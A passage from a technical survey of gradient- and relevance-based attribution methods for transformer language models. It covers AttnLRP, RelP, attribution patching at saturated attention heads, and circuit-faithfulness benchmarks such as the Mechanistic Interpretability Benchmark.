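In the three-token example, this gives the same attributions as multiplying each weight by its gradient. The query and keys receive nothing.

Normalization violates conservation much more severely. Ordinary gradients preserve only a fraction $\epsilon/(\epsilon + \text{variance})$ of the relevance, where $\epsilon$ is the small constant that prevents division by zero. For a variance of 1 and a typical $\epsilon$ of $10^{-6}$, that is about a millionth. Holding the scale constant restores conservation here too.

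Ali and colleagues tested both changes on nine datasets of text, molecules and handwritten digits. For text, they started with a sentence of "unknown" tokens, restored the original tokens from most to least relevant, and measured the average probability of the correct class along the way. These are the averages of their published scores over the nine datasets:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
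| Activation times ordinary gradient | 0.728 |
| Attention weights constant | 0.737 |
| Normalization scales constant | 0.777 |
| Both constant | 0.783 |

The constant-attention rule alone raised the score on six datasets and lowered it on two. Most of the benefit came from the normalization rule. Adding the constant-attention rule to it improved the score on all nine datasets, but by at most 0.015.

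### AttnLRP's rule for the softmax

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that holding attention weights constant gives queries and keys no attribution. Their method assigns half of a head's relevance to the values and half to the attention weights. They justify the split with Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over all orders of adding the factors. A product is zero unless both factors are present, so each gets half the credit.

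The relevance of the weights then passes through the softmax to the scores:

$$R(z_j) = z_j\Big(R(a_j) - a_j\sum_k R(a_k)\Big).$$

If everything after the head is linear, $R(a_j) = \tfrac12 a_j g_j$, and AttnLRP's softmax rule becomes $\tfrac12 z_j a_j(g_j - \bar g)$, which is half the score times its ordinary gradient. AttnLRP therefore uses the softmax Jacobian unchanged, and adding a constant to all the scores changes how it divides relevance among them.

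The rule also doesn't conserve relevance among the scores. In the three-token example, relevance of 0.700 enters the softmax, but the scores receive −0.266, 0.196 and 0, which sum to −0.070. Achtibat and colleagues assign the remaining 0.770 to a hidden bias. They argue that the softmax needs one because it produces equal, nonzero weights even when every score is zero.

Some earlier LRP variants assigned all the relevance to the scores. This fails for the third token because its score is 0 and the next step divides by the score, so any relevance it received would become enormous. In an example from Llama 2 7B, such rules produced relevances of up to about $10^{15}$, while those from AttnLRP and the constant-attention rule stayed between −4 and 4.

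At a saturated head, AttnLRP has the same weakness as the gradient. In the two-key example, the first token's value receives a relevance of 0.49998. The same amount enters the softmax, but only 0.0002 reaches the first score, and the query and key each get half of that. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the derivative vanishes when a weight approaches 1, but reply that relevance can still flow through the values. That preserves some of the token's relevance, but the query still receives almost none. At such a head, AttnLRP amounts to the constant-attention rule with half as much relevance assigned to the values.

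They suggest raising the temperature when the softmax at a model's output is saturated, but they didn't test this. GIM raises the softmax temperature inside attention heads.

In the AttnLRP paper's experiments, AttnLRP did better than the constant-attention method, but the gains varied a lot. One test measures the area between two curves, one for removing the least relevant tokens first and one for removing the most relevant first. On Wikipedia text with Llama 2 7B, this area was 7.85 for the constant-attention method and 10.93 for AttnLRP. A question-answering test measures how often the token ranked most relevant belongs to the correct answer. AttnLRP raised this share from 50% to 96% with Mixtral 8x7B, but only from 91% to 94% with Flan-T5-XL.

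Achtibat and colleagues attribute the difference to Mixtral's additional nonlinear parts, which include a softmax that routes tokens to different expert layers. The large gain is therefore not clear evidence about attention. For an image model with standard layers, the area was 6.06 with constant attention weights and 6.19 with AttnLRP. Changing the rule for linear layers had made a larger difference, raising the area from 2.53 to 6.06. Achtibat and colleagues recommend bypassing the softmax in image models when compute matters, since its gradients add noise.

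### RelP

*RelP* brings LRP into attribution patching. In LRP, an activation's relevance equals the activation times a coefficient $\rho$ that the backward pass computes. RelP uses this coefficient where attribution patching uses the gradient:

$$\hat I_{\text{RelP}}(n) = (u'-u)^{\top}\rho.$$

It needs the same two forward passes and one backward pass. The paper lists these rules for transformers:

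| Part of the model | Backward pass |
|---|---|
| Normalization | Hold the scale constant |
| Activation function, written as $x\cdot\phi(x)$ | Hold $\phi(x)$ constant |
| Linear layer | Use the ordinary derivative, or an LRP variant that reduces noise |
| Gated product | Halve the gradient |
| Attention | Hold the attention weights constant |

The activation rule fills a gap in early LRP implementations for transformers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that these implementations used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks.

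According to the appendix, none of the RelP experiments used the attention rule, so gradients still passed through the softmax. For all eight models, the experiments held normalization scales constant, applied the activation rule, and used ordinary derivatives for linear layers. Only the Qwen2 and Gemma models needed the halving rule, since the others have no gated products.

The main test used 100 pairs of prompts from the recipient task, with the two names swapped in the corrupted prompt. The table shows the correlation with activation patching, first for attribution patching and then for RelP:

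| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 → 0.993 | 0.961 → 0.982 | 0.671 → 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 → 0.967 | 0.981 → 0.986 | 0.728 → 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 → 0.948 | 0.879 → 0.903 | 0.695 → 0.874 |
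| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 → 0.981 | 0.933 → 0.965 | 0.684 → 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |

RelP was much more accurate than attribution patching for MLP outputs, especially in GPT-2 Large, where attribution patching had almost no correlation with the true effects. For attention outputs, attribution patching was already accurate in most models. Six of the eight correlations changed by at most 0.032, and the one for GPT-2 Small fell. RelP was least accurate in Qwen2-7B, the largest model, so these results don't establish that it works well in large models.

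A second experiment compared RelP with integrated gradients on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. Both methods scored features from sparse autoencoders, using 300 examples to find circuits and 100 others to test them. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, and somewhat more faithful when the circuits were made of neurons. RelP needed only one backward pass, which makes it attractive for screening. But the experiment covered only one grammatical task in a very small model, and the evaluation left out the first third of each circuit.

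### Why leaving out part of the derivative can help

An ordinary derivative is the best linear prediction for tiny changes, but patches are often large. For the Swish function at an input of 2, holding the sigmoid constant underestimated a small change by 19%. But if a patch moves the input from 2 to 0, the output falls by 1.76, which matches the constant-sigmoid estimate exactly, while the ordinary derivative gives 2.18. If the patch moves the input to −2 instead, the output falls by 2.00, and the constant-sigmoid estimate of 3.52 is still closer than the ordinary derivative's 4.36.

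Holding the normalization scale constant can also remove errors, but it isn't always more accurate. If a patch halves the whole residual stream just before the last normalization, the logits barely change. The ordinary derivative correctly predicts almost no effect, but a constant scale predicts that the logits fall by half. RelP applied the normalization and activation rules together in every model, so its results don't show which rule matters more. The earlier finding that residual stream errors were about the same in a GPT-2 without normalization suggests that the activation rule may account for much of the gain.

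Leaving out the score path can reduce errors for a similar reason. It amounts to estimating the path's effect as zero, which is better than a gradient estimate that has the wrong sign or is more than twice the true effect. When the two-key score gap goes from 0 to 10, attribution patching is off by 2.0, while an estimate of zero is off by 0.50. If a head starts with its attention split evenly between two tokens, zero is the better estimate once the gap changes by more than about 3.8. This is a weak reason to prefer the rule, since the query-key fix gives the right answer in the same example.

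Another reason is that many effects may not depend on changes in attention. For example, when Tanyel and Ayvaz patched a token's whole state and froze all later attention patterns, 90% of the effect remained. For patches like these, an estimate that ignores the score path but is otherwise accurate would lose only about a tenth of the average effect.

The result doesn't carry over to every kind of patch. Tanyel and Ayvaz also trained single directions to change the output as much as possible. Inside the network, these directions usually had larger effects than the whole state, and most of the excess came through attention. Holding the weights constant would leave out that part of their effect.

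### Zero relevance for queries and keys

When attention weights are held constant, the estimated effect of every query and key is exactly zero, whatever the prompt or patch. At heads with moderately concentrated attention, attribution patching can often rank queries and keys usefully, but the constant-attention rule leaves them all tied. Its estimates therefore can't help an experimenter choose which ones to verify first.

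The same problem affects earlier components. If an MLP output matters only because it changes where later heads attend, every path from it to the metric passes through the scores, so its estimate is zero too. If it also supplies information through the values, the estimate includes only that contribution.

The correlation can be high despite such omissions. Suppose 10 of 100 MLP outputs have an effect of 1 and the rest have no effect. An estimate that wrongly assigns zero to one of the ten but is otherwise perfect still has a correlation of 0.94 with the true effects, close to RelP's 0.956 in GPT-2 Large. A correlation computed over MLP outputs also doesn't include queries or keys. RelP's experiments patched the residual stream and the outputs of attention and MLP layers, so they don't show how well the method would find a query at a saturated head, even in the version with the score path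 intact.

One could combine RelP with the query-key fix. The fix would recompute the attention weights for a patched query, and RelP's coefficients would replace the gradients $g_j$ that carry the change through later layers. The combined estimate would account for the softmax and some of the downstream nonlinearity, but the RelP paper doesn't test this combination.

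## Sensitivity, effect and contribution as different targets

Papers use the word "importance" for three different quantities. The sensitivity of the metric to an activation is the metric's derivative with respect to that activation at one input. The effect of an activation is the change in the metric when a particular replacement takes its place. The contribution of an activation is its share of the output that the model actually produced, under some rule for dividing up that output. RelP predicts the effect of a patch using coefficients that LRP uses to calculate contributions. These are different tasks, and a gradient by itself does neither.

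### Three answers for one head

In the two-key example, the three quantities disagree about what matters:

| | Score gap | First token's value |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |
| Effect of the patch | −0.9999 | 0 |
| Contribution, with attention weights constant | 0 | 0.99995 |

The first token's value supplies practically the whole output, but patching it does nothing because it equals 1 on both inputs. Reversing the score gap changes almost all of the output, although the gap itself has no share of it. If the corrupted value were 0, the value's sensitivity, effect and contribution would all have the same size, because the output is linear in the values. Confusing the three quantities is therefore often harmless for values, but not for queries and keys.

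The small gradient at this saturated head correctly measures sensitivity. Lowering the score gap by 0.1 lowers the metric by 0.0000048, and the gradient predicts 0.0000045. Someone who wants to know whether rounding the stored keys will disturb the head can rely on the gradient. The error occurs only when attribution patching multiplies the gradient by −20 and treats the result, −0.0009, as the effect of the patch.

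Sensitivity also depends on units. If we halve a head's queries and double its keys, every score stays the same, but the derivative with respect to the query doubles. Raw gradients are therefore a poor way to compare components. Multiplying the gradient by the activation difference removes this dependence.

### What each family of methods estimates

Attribution patching, the query-key fix and the second-order corrections all estimate the effect of replacing one activation. Integrated gradients give this effect exactly if the path changes only that activation. If the path changes many activations together, the method assigns each a share of their joint effect.

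The constant-attention rule, the detached Jacobian and attention weights multiplied by their gradients all measure contributions. RelP takes its coefficients from this group, but it was tested as an estimate of effects, by correlating its results with those of activation patching. GIM is meant to estimate the effect of changing several interacting quantities together, which helps explain why it did well on circuits and badly on single heads.

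### Activation patching as the reference

Most error figures for these methods use activation patching as the ground truth, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* calls it the gold standard. But activation patching measures only the effect of one particular replacement. Reversing the score gap changes almost the whole metric, but narrowing it to 5 or widening it to 15 changes almost nothing. The same query on the same clean prompt can therefore be decisive or irrelevant, depending on the corrupted prompt. That's fine for a question such as why the model answered "Spain" and not "China", but it means that an effect isn't a property of the component alone.

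The effect also depends on how much of an activation we replace. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that replacing the whole state just before the output must have the same effect as swapping the entire prompt. On a movie-review task with the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, they replaced that state along only one direction, trained to make the patched model give the other answer. This changed the output three times as much as replacing the whole state. To first order, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so the rest of the state must have an effect of the opposite sign. A larger effect is therefore not necessarily better evidence that the model relies on a component, especially if we selected the component for its large effect.

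Redundancy is a more familiar problem. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 on the recipient task, where one group of heads copies the recipient's name and backup heads take over when an experimenter ablates that group. Patching each group separately gives the main heads an effect of 0.14 and the backups 0.74, which is the wrong order if we want to know which heads normally copy the name. Averaging over sets of components, and holding some later components at their clean values so that they can't compensate, gives 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups.

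Holding later components constant doesn't always improve results, though. In their search for circuits, holding all of them constant lowered every evaluation score on GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, it made the circuits more specific to their task but worse on the other two measures.

### Choosing a target

The effect is the right target for finding candidates to verify, because it is what verification measures. A raw sensitivity can be large for an activation that is identical on both prompts and so has no effect. Contributions computed with constant attention weights give every query and key the same score, zero. However, an effect requires a second prompt. *CircuitKIT* lists EAP, EAP-IG, EAP-GP and RelP as needing a clean and a corrupted input.

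Contributions are attractive for explaining a single output because they need only the prompt that produced it and can add up to that output. They show which tokens supplied the information, but explaining why the head attended to those tokens requires a patch or a decomposition of the score gap.

Building a circuit requires measuring joint effects, because the experimenter removes many components at once. Patching everything outside the circuit tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, and patching the circuit tests whether it is necessary. If the model has backup components, a circuit can be sufficient without being necessary.

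### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, released in 2025, tests sufficiency. It uses four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B, on the recipient task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Each method supplies circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's edges. With $m$ for the logit difference between the right answer and the corrupted prompt's answer, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a model $N$ is

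$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the result with everything patched. The benchmark's first score, CPR, is the area under $f$ across circuit sizes, so higher is better. Its other score, CMD, is the area between $f$ and 1, so lower is better.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, published results on private test data. These are averages of their scores over eleven combinations of model and task:

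| Method | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.93 | 0.075 |
| EAP-IG, path through embeddings | 1.56 | 0.068 |
| EAP-IG, path through activations | 1.30 | 0.095 |

The path through embeddings beats EAP on CPR in all eleven combinations. On CMD, it is better in four, worse in three and equal in four. The CPR and CMD scores can't come from the same circuits, because an average faithfulness of 1.56 means an average distance from 1 of at least 0.56.

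The results also depend on what replaces the original activations. The benchmark uses activations from the corrupted prompt. When EAP instead estimated the effect of replacing activations with their averages, its average CPR fell from 0.93 to 0.47.

MAttr, the method that now leads the leaderboard, learns its ranking of components. In September 2026, *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reported an average CPR of 5.6 for MAttr, against 1.95 for the runner-up. At each training step, MAttr picks a circuit size at random, patches components outside the circuit, and adjusts its scores so that the model keeps its original answer. After one step of ordinary gradient descent, its expected scores match a version of integrated gradients.

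Like GIM's circuits, MAttr's outperform the full model on this score. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that CPR has no upper limit and gives large circuits most of the weight. Vaidyanathan and colleagues evaluated MAttr's published circuits on twelve combinations and found an average CMD of about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for their own method, JuntaLearner. MAttr is therefore very good at finding components that promote the right answer, but its circuits match the model's behaviour poorly.

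### Rankings under other measures

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ranked attention heads for five tasks in each of three models. They measured faithfulness, necessity (how much performance disappears when they patch the circuit itself), and specificity (necessity minus the average damage to other tasks). Their averages give small circuits more weight and no extra credit for outperforming the full model:

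| Measure | EAP | EAP-IG | Exact patching of each head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Necessity | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Specificity | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.47 |

Here plain EAP beats EAP-IG on all three measures when heads are ranked by their signed scores. Ranking them by the absolute value of their scores instead puts EAP-IG slightly ahead on faithfulness and necessity.

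JuntaLearner, which learns which sets of heads do the most damage when patched together, scored 0.59, 0.65 and 0.48 with one configuration per model, almost the same as exact patching of single heads. Interactions matter for GPT-2's backup heads, but accounting for them barely improved the averages. The practical gain was speed on the largest model, where training took about 15 minutes and exact patching took 97.

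MAttr had higher faithfulness than JuntaLearner in eight of the fifteen cases, but lower necessity in twelve and lower specificity in thirteen. This fits how they are trained, since MAttr patches everything outside the circuit, while JuntaLearner patches the circuit itself.

Researchers can test attribution methods without treating patching results as the truth by using small models whose circuits are known in advance. On 16 such models from InterpBench, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) found that missed edges made up 72% of EAP's errors and 75% of EAP-IG's. This suggests that false negatives are a problem even with integrated gradients. But the balance between missed and spurious edges also depends on how many edges a method keeps, so the result isn't evidence that the softmax in particular is responsible.

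### Consistency and specificity

A faithful circuit may still apply to only one prompt, or consist of components that every task needs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested both possibilities with EAP-IG and RelP on six tasks and five models. It selected the top 10% of components for each of 1,000 examples per task, then defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half of the examples.

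With whole heads and MLP layers as components, the circuits were consistent across examples of the same task. The task circuit covered a median of 89% of the components selected for an individual example under EAP-IG, and 78% under RelP. But the circuits weren't specific to their tasks. Under EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. Under RelP, the difference was 5.4 points.

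Individual MLP neurons gave the opposite result. Median coverage was about 4% under both methods, while the specificity gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points. The ablations set activations to zero, which differs from the replacement the scores estimate. Using average activations instead led to the same conclusions.

Changing the method altered the circuits more than changing the task did. EAP-IG's and RelP's circuits for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. The two methods' component scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports more agreement in models that judge the quality of text, with a 42% overlap between the top 200 edges from a gradient method and those from a relevance method. It suggests that several sparse circuits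 may produce the same behaviour, in which case disagreement between methods doesn't prove that either is wrong.

### Saturated heads in these benchmarks

None of these comparisons isolates saturated heads. When the components are whole heads, the experimenter patches their outputs, which don't pass through the heads' own softmax. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark's whole-component tests, Arora and colleagues found that weak gradient methods differed clearly from MAttr on MLP layers but not on attention heads. Differences in score may therefore be weak evidence of how well each method handles attention.

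The same concern applies to the consistency study. MLP layers made up 93.5% and 98.5% of EAP-IG's circuits in the two Gemma-2 models. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for the six tasks shared 17 components, only three of which were heads. One of these heads sends 7.9 times as much attention to the beginning-of-text token as to the body of the prompt, so it may well be saturated, but the study doesn't test its queries and keys separately.

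Edge circuits can include connections into queries and keys, but the published benchmark scores combine these with all other edges. A method could miss many of the queries that determine where saturated heads attend and still score well if the tasks depend mostly on other connections. The Pythia-12B comparison by Kramár and colleagues is still the most direct evidence that gradient attribution fails at saturated attention. A benchmark for this failure would group query and key patches by the largest attention weight on the clean input, then compare estimated and true effects within each group.
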